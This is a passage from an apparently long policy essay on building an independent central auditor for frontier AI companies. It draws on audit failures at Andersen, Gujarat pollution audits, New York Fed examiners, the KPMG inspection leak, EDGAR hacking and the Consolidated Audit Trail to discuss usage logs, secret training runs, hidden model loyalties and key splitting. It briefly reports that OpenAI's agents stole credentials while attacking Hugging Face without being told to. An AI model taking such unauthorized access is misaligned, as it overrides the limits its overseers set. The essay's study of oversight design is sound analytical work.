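The evidence that consulting fees generally corrupt audits is therefore fairly weak, though the case records show two specific conflicts. Allgyer's pay depended partly on what he sold to the company he audited, and Andersen's consultants had helped to build the structures its auditors had to judge. Both would be good reasons to separate auditing from consulting even if non-audit fees had no effect on average. But even after separating them, Andersen would still have had an audit worth $25 million a year that the client could take away.

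### How far this applies to a central auditor

The most relevant part of the case for AI is that Andersen did not fail for lack of access. Fourteen of its partners could discuss Fastow's conflict of interest in detail, while the committee that was supposed to receive their findings heard that everything was in order. An AI auditor with complete usage logs could fail in the same way if the people who manage its relationship with a company also decide which doubts to pass on. Self-review is a problem for AI auditors too, because an evaluator that helps a company design its monitoring system will find it harder to report later that the system doesn't work.

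An AI company, though, couldn't replace a central auditor, or offer it more consulting work if the law forbade that. It could still complain about a particular inspector, as Enron did about Bass, or hire the auditor's staff, as Waste Management did, because neither tactic depends on being able to change auditors.

However, a monopoly would also remove one reason ordinary auditors stay honest. If DeFond and his colleagues are right, accounting firms resist pressure from clients because they fear losing their reputation, and Andersen's clients did leave within weeks of the indictment. AI companies could not leave a disgraced central auditor, and a government might hesitate to close it with no replacement ready. Andersen's partners risked a scandal even though their clients could leave, and a central auditor's staff would have less to fear from one.

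Auditors of AI would also have vaguer rules to apply. Andersen could compare the Raptors with a written accounting standard, yet it persuaded itself for more than a year that they were acceptable. No comparable standard limits how much a chief executive can use a model unmonitored, so an auditor could more easily talk itself into approving such use.

Enron and Waste Management are also extreme cases, which investigators examined because the audits had failed. They show how an auditor can lose its independence, but not how often this happens. Bad accounts tend to come to light eventually, because a company that hides its losses runs short of money. But if an auditor missed a secret loyalty in an AI model, the loyalty might stay hidden until somebody used it.

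## Does an auditor stay independent if the company neither chooses nor pays it?

The companies Andersen audited paid its fees and could replace it. A central auditor of AI wouldn't have that problem if it were appointed by law and paid by someone other than the companies it audits. An experiment in India suggests that this kind of change can make auditors far more honest. But American bank examiners already work on roughly these terms, and some have still been too lenient with the banks.

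### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the original system, each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants and report to the factory and the state regulator. This system already had safeguards: an audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, its teams had to be recertified every two years, and it could lose its licence for filing false reports.

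These safeguards achieved very little. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, but factories paid an average of about 24,000 (roughly $480) for an audit. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

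The researchers worked with the regulator to change the terms for 233 of the 473 factories in their sample, chosen at random, during 2009 and 2010. The other 240 kept the old system. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of the 233 factories, and a central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover real measurements. Engineering colleges that never audited these factories then repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually about ten days later. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how well their readings matched the colleges' readings. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

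At the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of factories still audited under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of the sample was within the legal limit for suspended particles, a common air pollutant, but the colleges found that 59 per cent exceeded it. Most of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, where a factory would pass without attracting attention. Across all the pollutants, about 29 per cent of readings falsely showed compliance.

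The new terms reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked for factories in both groups at once. These firms reported more pollution at the factories with the new terms, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, factories under the new terms also polluted less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the usual spread between readings. This result is less certain than the one about reporting because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

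Only the worst polluters cleaned up, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, probably because other factories did not expect the regulator to act on honest reports. The regulator rarely threatened to close a factory that was slightly over the limit, but it threatened closure or cut off the utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit.

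The trial tested all the changes as a package, so it can't show how much of the effect came from random assignment, central payment, repeat checks or the bonus. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay would have done much without the checks, since auditors could have taken the money and reported as before. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, though something else could have changed at the same time. The trial also lasted only two years, and the colleges might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors they checked. Around 30 per cent of factories filed no audit in a given year under either system.

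Gujarat's regulator was persuaded, and in 2015 it issued guidelines that require auditors to be assigned at random, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Auditors now also receive a predetermined fee, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. This shows that a government can run such a system, but it does not show that the auditors have stayed honest.

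### Bank examiners at the New York Fed

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, one of 12 regional banks in the US central banking system, supervises some of the country's largest banks and has stationed examiners inside them. A bank doesn't choose its examiners, pay their salaries or decide when they leave. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to this kind of supervision.

After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, wanted to know how supervision could improve. Beim (2014), then a professor at Columbia Business School, told the Senate that Dudley offered him the project in 2009. *Inside New York Fed* (2014), a ProPublica investigation reprinted by Common Dreams, reports Beim's finding that managers made decisions by consensus and layers of vetting weakened examiners' conclusions. He also found that examiners feared making a mistake or contradicting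 their superiors, and that gatekeepers used their authority to protect the banks.

One supervisor told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officials asked him to remove the remark, and he refused, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), another reprint of the same investigation.

Beim's report, as quoted in Bloomberg News' *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump*, said that examiners deferred because they depended on staying on good terms with bankers, and many thought they would get further by avoiding confrontation. An examiner needs documents and explanations every day, and bankers who like the examiner will provide them faster. A bank's success can also intimidate its supervisors. At a hearing recorded in the Senate Banking Committee's *Regulatory Capture* (2015), Senator Sherrod Brown quoted a Fed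 supervisor who had found it very hard to challenge a bank earning $4 billion to $5 billion a quarter.

The hearing followed the release of recordings by Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who had joined the New York Fed in late 2011 to examine Goldman Sachs. The Fed dismissed her about seven months later. She had secretly recorded many hours of meetings, and ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published extracts in September 2014. In them, the Fed's senior examiner at Goldman called a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander "legal but shady". The Fed's team had suspected that the deal was window dressing.

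Segarra said the Fed had dismissed her because she refused to change her finding that Goldman had no adequate policy on conflicts of interest. The Fed said it had dismissed her for poor performance. She sued in 2013 and lost, before a federal judge in 2014 and on appeal in 2015. The law she relied on protects people who report a violation of a law or regulation, and the appeal court held that the Fed guidance she cited was neither. The courts therefore never decided why the Fed had dismissed her.

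Dudley gave the senators a reasonable answer about the Santander deal. He said the Fed's lawyers had judged it legal, Spain's central bank had no objection, and the banks had disclosed it publicly. The Fed had also made Goldman tell Santander that the Fed had not approved it. A regulator can't block every transaction it dislikes, so allowing this one is weak evidence of capture.

His answer about the Fed's culture was less convincing. He said the New York Fed had carried out the vast majority of Beim's recommendations. Its performance reviews now considered whether examiners spoke up, and it made examiners spend more time at headquarters. It also heard from examiners who did not work at the same bank every day, through reviews that covered several banks. A committee drawn from across the Federal Reserve made the most important decisions, and only three of its 16 members came from the New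 York Fed. But Beim remained critical, and Central Banking's *New York Fed consultant slams bank's ‘intensely deferential' regulatory culture* reports his view that the Fed "frequently hammered down" employees who spoke out.

The Fed also continued to move examiners to a different bank after three to five years. If capture sets in within three weeks, as the supervisor told Beim, that is much too slow.

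The New York Fed is an imperfect test of an auditor that companies don't choose. Senator Jack Reed pointed out that banks elect some of the directors who help select its president. Dudley replied that directors who represent the banks have no vote on the appointment, and that the Board of Governors in Washington must approve it. There was also no comparison group of examiners hired and paid by the banks, who might well have been worse. But the case does show that examiners with secure salaries and a legal right to be in the building can still come to depend on the goodwill of the people they examine.

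### Do examiners trade leniency for jobs?

Brown also said at the hearing that an examiner had left the New York Fed for Goldman Sachs and then received confidential information from a former colleague. The obvious worry about such "revolving door" job moves is that examiners go easy on banks that might hire them.

*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) used a large sample of public CVs to track moves between regulators and private employers. It found that moves in both directions were more common when enforcement was intense. This fits poorly with a simple exchange of favours for jobs. If such exchanges were common, one would expect more examiners to leave for banks when enforcement was lax.

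They prefer an explanation they call "regulatory schooling". When rules are strict and complicated, banks value people who understand them, so examiners can improve their job prospects by becoming good at enforcing the rules. But this gives examiners a reason to favor complicated rules, which may not make banks safer.

The study is a good reason not to treat every job move as a bribe, but it doesn't show that any particular examiner is innocent. It looks at overall patterns across US states, which could easily hide a few corrupt bargains. Intense enforcement might also lead banks to hire examiners for their contacts. One of the three economists, David Lucca, worked at the New York Fed, which doesn't make the finding wrong but is an awkward tie in a study of regulators' independence.

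### How much honesty has to pay

The economist Jean Tirole described this problem in general terms in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). An owner hires a supervisor to watch a worker, and the worker may offer the supervisor something in return for hiding bad news. With AI, the public is the owner, the auditor is the supervisor and the company is the worker. The public has to make honesty at least as attractive to the auditor as the company's best possible offer.

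Suppose that the auditor's silence is worth D to the company. The company would then give up to D to get it. Later versions of Tirole's model allow for favours losing some of their value on the way, because a secret payment is risky to accept and nobody can enforce a promise of future work in court. If a favour worth D to the company is worth only kD to the auditor, with k below 1, the auditor will report honestly only if

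reward for honesty ≥ kD.

The reward is how much better off the auditor is after reporting than after staying silent, not counting the favour. It can include a bonus, a better reputation or avoiding punishment.

For example, suppose reporting a fault would cost a company $10 million in delays, and the auditor values each dollar of favours at 30 cents. The company would offer at most $10 million in favours, which would be worth $3 million to the auditor. If honesty is worth only $1 million to the auditor, it gains $2 million by accepting that offer and keeping quiet.

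The public could close that gap in three ways. It could raise the reward for honesty to $3 million. It could make favours harder to deliver, so that k falls to 0.1 and the company's best offer is worth $1 million. Or it could make silence less valuable. If there is a two-thirds chance that somebody else will report the fault, silence is worth about $3.3 million to the company, and its best offer again falls to $1 million.

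It would be much harder to put a price on silence about a plot to seize power. If that silence were worth $10 billion to the plotters, even a k of 0.001 would allow a $10 million offer to the auditor, and nobody could sensibly pay every inspector enough to match that. Protection would have to come mainly from making favours hard to deliver and secrets hard to keep, and from hiring people who won't sell their silence.

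The favour can be something other than money. A future job is legal, and less value is lost than with a bribe because the company gains an employee. Access can be an even better favour, because a company may give up very little by letting an evaluator back in, while the evaluator may be unable to work without it. In that case k could be above 1, and the auditor would need a reward larger than D. Good relations count too, because quick answers and friendly staff make an inspector's daily work easier.

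The model leaves out some important things. It assumes the auditor is purely self-interested, whereas many people would report a plot even if doing so badly harmed them. It also assumes a deal, but Beim's examiners seem to have become deferential without anyone proposing one. In Tirole's original model, the supervisor can hide evidence but can't invent it. A real auditor that earned a bonus for each problem it found would have a reason to exaggerate. Gujarat avoided this by paying auditors for accuracy rather than for reporting problems.

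### Cooling-off periods and company shares

An AI auditor would find it hard to avoid hiring from the companies it inspects. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised non-profits and government institutes together employed only a few hundred people full-time to evaluate the safety of frontier AI. The researchers recommend cooling-off periods for people who move in either direction between auditors and the companies they audit.

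A cooling-off period makes a job offer less valuable as a favour, because the person has to wait to take the job and the company might change its mind. But the rule would be unusually severe for a central auditor's staff, because it would bar them from every leading AI company at once, and so probably from most of the best-paid jobs in their field. An accountant who can't join one client can still work for dozens of other companies.

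A long ban could put good people off joining. If the schooling explanation is right, some people become regulators partly because the experience helps their later careers, and the ban would remove that benefit. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi also found that bank regulators were already keeping staff for shorter periods, especially the better educated. A central auditor could make the ban easier to accept by paying former staff while they wait, though this would be expensive.

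Brundage and colleagues suggest that where a long ban on people coming from AI companies would exclude too many experts, recent employees could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task, but not lead the audit. They admit that the lead auditor could then lead in name only while the subcontractor does the real work. This seems a serious weakness when searching for secret loyalties, since the person who best understands a company's training code may have helped write it.

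Owning shares in a company can bias an auditor even if nobody at the company tries to influence the audit. An auditor with $2 million in shares would lose $100,000 if an honest report cut the share price by 5 per cent. Brundage and colleagues would ban only lead auditors from holding shares directly, and let others on the team keep any shares they disclose. They worry that a complete ban would leave too few experts, and former employees of private companies often can't sell their shares quickly.

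A central auditor should probably be stricter about shareholdings. It would inspect all the leading companies, so moving an inspector who owns shares in one of them to a different inspection would help less, because bad news about one company may benefit its rivals. The auditor could give new staff a fixed period in which to sell their shares, and keep them away from inspections until they had done so.

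### Disclosure and payment by others

Brundage and colleagues want public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial interests. These are cheap and would help outsiders spot conflicts of interest, but the Gujarat trial suggests that knowing about a conflict may not change much. Before the trial, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the old audits were unreliable, so the regulator gave the reports little more than a formal review, and the factories kept buying them. Disclosure works best when somebody can use the information to remove an auditor or reject a report.

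The evidence for changing who pays is much stronger. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, a pool run by a regulator, business customers and an industry levy as possible sources of money. They don't recommend one over the others because they think the evidence is still limited, but they call for progress away from direct payment by the end of 2026. Stein and colleagues recommend funding government AI institutes and outside auditors with a mixture of public money and industry fees.

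Insurers have good reason to want accurate reports about risks they might have to pay for. They have less reason to look for a planned coup, because whoever seized power would probably block any claims. A compulsory levy on the AI companies seems a better way to fund audits that look for one. The Gujarat trial supports paying auditors from a central pool, but it didn't test a levy, because the money in its pool was raised for the study.

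A levy would also prevent any one company from reducing the auditor's income by withdrawing its business. Rules in other industries often treat an auditor as too dependent on a client that supplies more than 10 or 15 per cent of its fees. An auditor paid equally by each client would need at least seven clients to stay within 15 per cent, and there are only a handful of leading AI companies. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, or that auditors could also take other work.

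### Access and repeat checks

None of this would remove the pressure on evaluators that depend on companies for access. METR takes no fee for its risk assessments, but says its need for good working relationships affected which redactions it contested. Brundage and colleagues note that mandatory audits, standard terms and regulatory oversight have partly reduced this pressure in other industries.

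A legal right of access would prevent a company from locking out an auditor that criticised it. But the New York Fed's examiners had such a right and still wanted the bankers' cooperation. An AI auditor could depend less on company staff if it received logs and compute records automatically, though its inspectors would still need help with anything the records don't explain.

The repeat checks may be the most useful lesson from Gujarat. Cooling-off periods and central funding make dishonesty less tempting, but they don't reveal whether it has happened. A second team could review a random sample of the sessions that the central auditor had cleared. This would be easier than rechecking pollution because a stored log doesn't change between visits. But judging the results would be harder, since two honest reviewers can disagree about whether a training job looks suspicious, whereas the colleges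 could compare two numbers.

Random samples would also seldom include a very rare abuse. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical idea by the economist David Rahman that could help. The person in charge secretly changes something at random to see whether the supervisor reports it. For an AI auditor, this could mean placing records of a staged secret training run among the real ones.

Somebody at the company would probably have to help stage the run, and could warn the auditor. The records would therefore have to be convincing, and very few people could be allowed to know about them. The testers would also need almost as much access as the auditor, and could grow too friendly with the auditor, as the colleges might have done in Gujarat.

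## How do an auditor's secrets get out, and what limits the damage?

Even an auditor that resists every bribe can lose its secrets when inspectors change jobs or outsiders break into its computers. The people whose records it keeps may also argue that it should never have collected them. US financial regulators have had all of these problems, and their experience applies fairly well to AI auditors because they also gather confidential information from a whole industry. The AI industry had its own dispute about leaks in autumn 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers and said they had mishandled sensitive information.

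### How KPMG learned what its inspectors would check

The PCAOB inspects a selection of each big accounting firm's audits, and it keeps its plans confidential so that the firm can't improve the selected files beforehand. KPMG badly wanted better inspection results after the PCAOB found fault with nearly half of the KPMG audits it inspected in 2013, according to the SEC's *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data* (2018).

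KPMG recruited Brian Sweet, a supervisor at the PCAOB. The SEC alleged that Sweet downloaded confidential material before he left and told his new bosses which KPMG clients the PCAOB planned to look at that year. He got updates from Cynthia Holder, who was still a PCAOB inspector. After Holder also moved to KPMG, a third PCAOB employee, Jeffrey Wada, passed her more inspection plans while he was seeking a job at the firm. Senior KPMG partners used the lists to rework the papers for audits of at least seven banks. The scheme ran from 2015 until February 2017.

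KPMG admitted the facts and paid $50 million to settle with the SEC in June 2019 (SEC, *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data*, 2019). Its staff had revised audit work papers after KPMG issued its audit reports, so the inspectors would have judged better files than those the firm had based its opinions on. The penalty also covered cheating by auditors on internal training exams, so it doesn't show how much the leak alone cost the firm.

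The criminal case went less well for the government. In March 2019 a jury convicted Wada and David Middendorf, a senior KPMG partner, of wire fraud, though it acquitted them of conspiring to defraud the SEC. The judge sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day in prison and Wada to nine months, but both stayed free on bail while they appealed. They argued that the inspection lists did not count as the "property" that the wire fraud law requires. The trial judge had rejected this argument because the PCAOB had spent time and money making the lists.

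Later rulings in other cases narrowed the meaning of property. In July 2023 prosecutors conceded, in a filing on the Second Circuit's *Motion Information Statement* form, that the lists had value only in the exercise of regulatory power. The appeal court sent the case back in December so that prosecutors could drop it, according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin*. Bloomberg Government's *KPMG Inspection Cheating Case Wraps But Painful Lessons Linger* (2024) reports that by March 2024 the courts had thrown out the convictions of all six people. The six were still barred from appearing before the SEC, and most had lost or given up their accounting licences.

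An AI auditor would have similar plans to protect, such as which sessions it will sample and what its software flags. Anyone who knew them could hide a training run where nobody would look. But those plans have little value except to the people under inspection, so under current US law an employee who leaked them might not be guilty of wire fraud. It would probably be easier to prosecute someone who stole an AI company's trade secrets from the auditor, because the company has a commercial interest in them. A law that created a central auditor would therefore need to make leaking the auditor's plans a specific crime.

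A cooling-off period would have delayed Sweet's move, but he would still have had the files. It would have done little to stop Wada, who leaked while he was only hoping for a job. The PCAOB later tightened its data security and set up an internal ethics tip line. An AI auditor could go further and draw some of its samples by lottery on the day of the inspection, so that no advance list of those samples could leak.

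### Trading on stolen results

Listed companies file their reports with the SEC through a system called EDGAR. They can send a test file first to check that the system will accept the real one. Some companies put their actual quarterly results in these test files before announcing them to the public.

In 2016 a Ukrainian hacker, Oleksandr Ieremenko, got past EDGAR's login controls and copied test files, according to the complaint summarised by the SEC (2019). He passed them to traders, who used them to buy and sell shares shortly before the companies published their earnings. Between May and October the traders did this with at least 157 earnings releases and made at least $4.1 million. The SEC reports that in July 2021 a federal court entered a default judgment against Ieremenko and one of the traders, neither of whom had contested the case.

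Ieremenko had previously hacked newswire services, which receive companies' announcements shortly before publication. He targeted places that hold many companies' secrets, and a central AI auditor would be another such place. The companies also gave EDGAR more than it needed, by putting real figures in test files when invented ones would have worked. An AI auditor could reduce this risk by refusing material it doesn't need and deleting the rest on a schedule.

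The damage from a similar theft at an AI auditor would probably last longer. Stolen earnings figures are worth nothing to a trader once the company announces them, whereas a stolen training method could help a rival for months, and stolen model weights could stay dangerous for as long as the model is useful. The auditor would also have to protect itself from the models it inspects. Without any person telling them to, OpenAI's agents stole credentials when they attacked Hugging Face.

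### The database that critics want to close

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is probably the nearest thing in finance to a complete usage log. It records orders for US shares and options, which lets regulators follow an order as brokers split it up or send it from market to market. In 2012 the SEC required the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body to plan it, because regulators had been piecing together data from separate and often incomplete systems.

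The CAT's critics object to the collection itself, whether or not anybody steals the data. *Brief of the Cato Institute as Amicus Curiae in Support of Petitioners* (Berry and Coleman, 2026), written for a libertarian think tank, argues that the government is demanding records about everyone before it suspects anyone, and that Congress never clearly authorised such a system. In 2019 the chair of the CAT's operating committee told senators that regulators don't have to enter a reason for each search because they see something abnormal and don't yet know what they are looking for. An AI auditor that screened every session would also have to search without knowing in advance what it was looking for.

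The New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA to Federal Court* (2026) says the CAT violates investors' rights to privacy, due process and free association. The Alliance represents two investors and a research centre in the lawsuit *Davidson v. Atkins*, and its senior lawyer on the case says even Congress could not authorise the database. *The SEC's CAT has hidden in alleys long enough* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article by a group that supports the lawsuit, cites the EDGAR intrusion as a reason to expect attacks on the CAT.

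The SEC has addressed some of this by removing personal data. In 2020 it stopped requiring brokers to report social security numbers, full dates of birth and account numbers. In February 2025 it did the same for the names, addresses and birth years of most American investors. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026) extended this to all customers in January 2026 and required the CAT's operators to delete the personal data they already held.

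Regulators can still follow one investor across markets because the CAT gives each customer a code. The broker scrambles the customer's social security number into an interim value and sends only that to the CAT. A separate part of the CAT turns this value into the code, which the broker never sees, and regulators search with the code. If they need a name, they ask the broker.

An AI auditor could use codes for employees in the same way, which would make it harder for anyone who stole its logs to tell who had done what. But asking for a name would be riskier than in finance, where a broker is usually not the suspect when a regulator asks about one of its customers. An AI company that received a question about employee 17 would learn whom the auditor was investigating, and might warn that person. So someone outside both the company and the auditor would have to keep the list of names.

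The CAT is still running, but its legal position is unsettled. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's plan for funding it but left the system intact, according to Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025). The SEC approved a revised funding plan in March 2026, which a trade association and the trading firm Citadel Securities have also challenged. The *Davidson* case had been on hold for a year by July 2026, when the SEC asked the court to extend the pause by six months.

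Katten's *Letting The CAT In* (2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take direct control of the CAT and fund it with money from Congress. Brokers would keep reporting nearly the same information, and only authorised regulatory staff could use it, and only for regulatory purposes. Mondaq's *The CAT’s New Diet* reports that the SEC has also let the CAT's operators delete data more than three years old. The SEC did this mainly to save money, but deleting old data also leaves less for a thief to steal.

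An AI auditor would have an easier case to make than the SEC in one respect, because it would mostly read what employees do on their employer's systems, where they can probably expect less privacy than an investor can with a broker. The case would be much closer if the logs included customers' conversations. Either way, the CAT's history suggests that the legislature should pass a clear law before a central auditor starts work, since the SEC set up the CAT by rule and has spent years defending it.

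### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 September 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI was investigating the leak.

OpenAI's security staff asked Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang to unlock their personal phones, according to the Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. The staff found that some of the three had used disappearing messages on Signal with an outside researcher. Balesni said the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped METR with the Hugging Face records, as the suspected leaker, but Greenblatt denies giving The Information anything confidential. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three researchers.

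OpenAI told the Associated Press (2026) and others that the employees it fired had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. NPR's account, published by KJZZ as *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, adds that OpenAI accused them of breaking its policies more than once, in ways that went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The company also said it hadn't approved Signal for this work, but that using the app was not the only reason for the firings.

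The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company and that OpenAI gave them no written explanation. Korbak says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He had sent Greenblatt a proposal on keeping models' reasoning readable, but says he removed company secrets first and had permission to discuss it.

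Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company to remove her access to the inbox almost a year earlier, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI said it had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what she did wrong.

Nobody has publicly established what information the three mishandled, whether any of it reached The Information, or whether OpenAI would have kept them if they had been less outspoken. The disappearing messages, which Korbak calls a basic security practice, do protect a conversation if someone steals a phone, but they also destroy evidence that might have cleared him. thezvi writes that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers because of OpenAI's past behaviour, which is a reason for suspicion but not evidence of what happened this time.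 Both accounts could be partly right, since a company can enforce a real rule against people it already wanted to lose.

Anthropic has reduced this kind of uncertainty by telling its staff in advance what they may not share with METR. The list includes "model architectures", the internal designs of its models, which it says have a high risk of leaking. A design can leak without anyone copying a file, because someone can remember its main idea. But designs also matter for safety. Korbak and Balesni worried about new ones that would let a model reason for longer without writing down its steps, and METR might not hear that a company was building such a model until it was finished. Anthropic could let its staff tell METR whether a new design makes a model's reasoning harder to read, without explaining how the design works.

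### What the main protections stop

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven security risks of letting outsiders evaluate a model. They include theft of the model, theft of enough know-how to rebuild it, accidental exposure, stolen logins and access that lasts too long. Wang's account of the inbox would be an example of the last. The paper recommends giving people only the access they need, for a limited time, and assuming that somebody will eventually break in. Google supported the work, which acknowledges that some of the threats are hypothetical and leaves government regulators out of its analysis.

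The table applies the same kind of thinking to a central auditor.

| Protection | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Reading on site, on the company's machines | Bulk copying; theft from the auditor's own computers | Whatever inspectors remember; the company can see what they read |
| Compartments, so that each inspector sees only part of the data | One inspector leaking everything | Plots that cross compartments; managers who can see them all |
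| Secure enclaves | The owner of a computer reading data while the computer processes it | Hardware flaws; incomplete records; whatever the results reveal |
| Software that answers questions without showing raw logs | Casual browsing | Combinations of questions that identify a person; rare abuse hidden in totals |
| Split keys | One person opening the archive alone | Key holders who obey the same person; copies made after opening |

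Reading files on site protects the company's secrets better than the auditor's. METR and Redwood used OpenAI's devices when they tested its monitors, and a company that controls the devices could record every file an inspector opens. It would then learn what the auditor was inspecting, which KPMG had to find out from people like Sweet. The auditor could hide its interests by also opening files it doesn't need, but this would take time and expose more of the company's secrets.

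Compartments make it harder for an auditor to find signs of a planned coup. Suppose one inspector reads requests to models, another reads changes to code and a third reads compute accounts. A secret training stage might leave one ordinary-looking entry with each inspector, and nobody would see all three. Software could connect the entries and show them to a small team, but that team would be an obvious target for anyone who wanted to bribe, threaten or recruit an inspector.

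A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer chip. It keeps data hidden from the computer's owner while the chip processes it, and it can prove which program is running. A company could load its logs and the auditor could load its search program, and each would see only the results they had agreed to release. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested enclaves for evaluating AI, but only with small systems. Nobody has shown that the method works for all the logs of a leading AI company. An enclave also can't detect whether the company left anything out of the logs.

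Software that answers an inspector's questions without showing the logs can still reveal individual records indirectly. Suppose an inspector asks how many sessions last week involved a secret project, and the software returns 41. The inspector then asks for the same count without employee 17, and the software returns 40. The inspector now knows that employee 17 had one session on the project.

The software could prevent this by adding a random number to every answer. If it typically adds or subtracts about five, the inspector learns almost nothing about employee 17 from a difference of one. But the inspector would also learn almost nothing about a single session of serious abuse, which is what a coup auditor most needs to find. This kind of software is therefore useful for checking general claims, such as how often staff bypass an approval, but someone investigating a suspected plot eventually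 has to open the raw records.

### Splitting the key among five people

The auditor could encrypt those records and divide the key so that no one person can open them. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. In a three-of-five version, each of five people holds a number. Any three people can combine their numbers to find the key, but two people can't learn anything about it from theirs.

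Here is a small example in which the key is 7. A computer chooses a formula that starts with the key, such as

7 + 2x + x²,

and gives each person the result for a different x. The five people receive 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. Suppose that the first three meet. Their numbers rise by 5 and then by 7. With a formula of this type the rise always grows by the same amount, here 2, so the step before 10 must have been 3. The key is therefore 10 − 3 = 7.

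If only the first two meet, they know that the numbers rise from 10 to 15, but they don't know how the rise changes. The step up to 10 could have been 3, 4 or anything else, so the key could be 7, 6 or any other number. Real systems use much larger numbers and a form of arithmetic that leaves them without even partial clues.

Splitting the key helps a great deal if the holders are independent. Suppose that each of them has a 10 per cent chance of agreeing to open the records for a bad purpose. A single key holder would then be a 10 per cent risk. The chance that at least three out of five would agree is

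10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086,

or a little under 1 per cent. The scheme also tolerates accidents, because any three people can still open the records if the other two lose their numbers.

Suppose one person appoints three of the five, these three do what they are told, and this person also has a 10 per cent chance of abusing the records. The risk goes back up to almost 11 per cent, slightly worse than with a single key holder. The mathematics still works, but one person now in effect controls three of the five numbers.

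That person could also keep the records closed. If the three appointees refuse to take part, the other two cannot open anything, even if they suspect a plot. So nobody should be able to appoint, dismiss or give orders to more than two of the five. Control of two is still a weakness, because someone who has it needs to persuade only one more holder. On the same assumptions, the risk would be about 3.5 per cent.

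A split key also protects the records only until somebody opens them, since anyone who can read a file can usually copy it. The auditor could limit the damage by using a different key for each week of each company's records, so that the key holders would open one week of one company's records instead of the whole archive.

### When secrecy silences a warning

An inspector who finds signs of a plot has to be able to tell somebody. Suppose she traces an unapproved training job to a chief executive, and her own director tells her to drop it. She could take the file to a judge or a legislator, but this would formally resemble what Wada did, because she would be giving confidential audit material to someone who wasn't supposed to have it. A rule that prohibited Wada's leak would also prohibit her disclosure unless it made an exception. That exception couldn't depend only on good motives, because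 someone leaking to get a job could claim them too.

A warning usually needs to contain much less than a leak, though. The inspector could write that somebody should compare training job 4,817 at a certain company with the approvals for that week. This would reveal that the job exists, but no code, weights or research results. The law could let any inspector or company employee send such a note to a short list of people outside the auditor, and those people could ask the key holders to open that week's records. Some notes would be mistaken or malicious, so the people on the list would need technical help to judge which ones to act on.

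People also have to believe they can send a warning without losing their jobs. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. Even if OpenAI's account is true, an employee who can't tell what the three researchers did wrong has good reason to say less to an evaluator. The researchers' letter asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

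Even with clear rules, people could still disagree about whether someone had broken them. OpenAI may be unable to publish its evidence without revealing the secrets it says it was protecting. An independent reviewer with permission to see those secrets could examine the evidence in private and announce only whether the dismissals were justified. A central auditor would need a similar reviewer for its own staff, and that reviewer shouldn't report to the auditor's director, who might be the person the warning was about.

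## How can a government weaken an auditor it dislikes?

A warning from inside an AI auditor is of little use if the government has already disabled the auditor. A government can do this without bribery or theft by dismissing the auditor's head, leaving that job empty, withholding funding or refusing access to records. US inspectors general have faced all four, much of it since January 2025, so there is now a good deal of evidence about which legal protections work.

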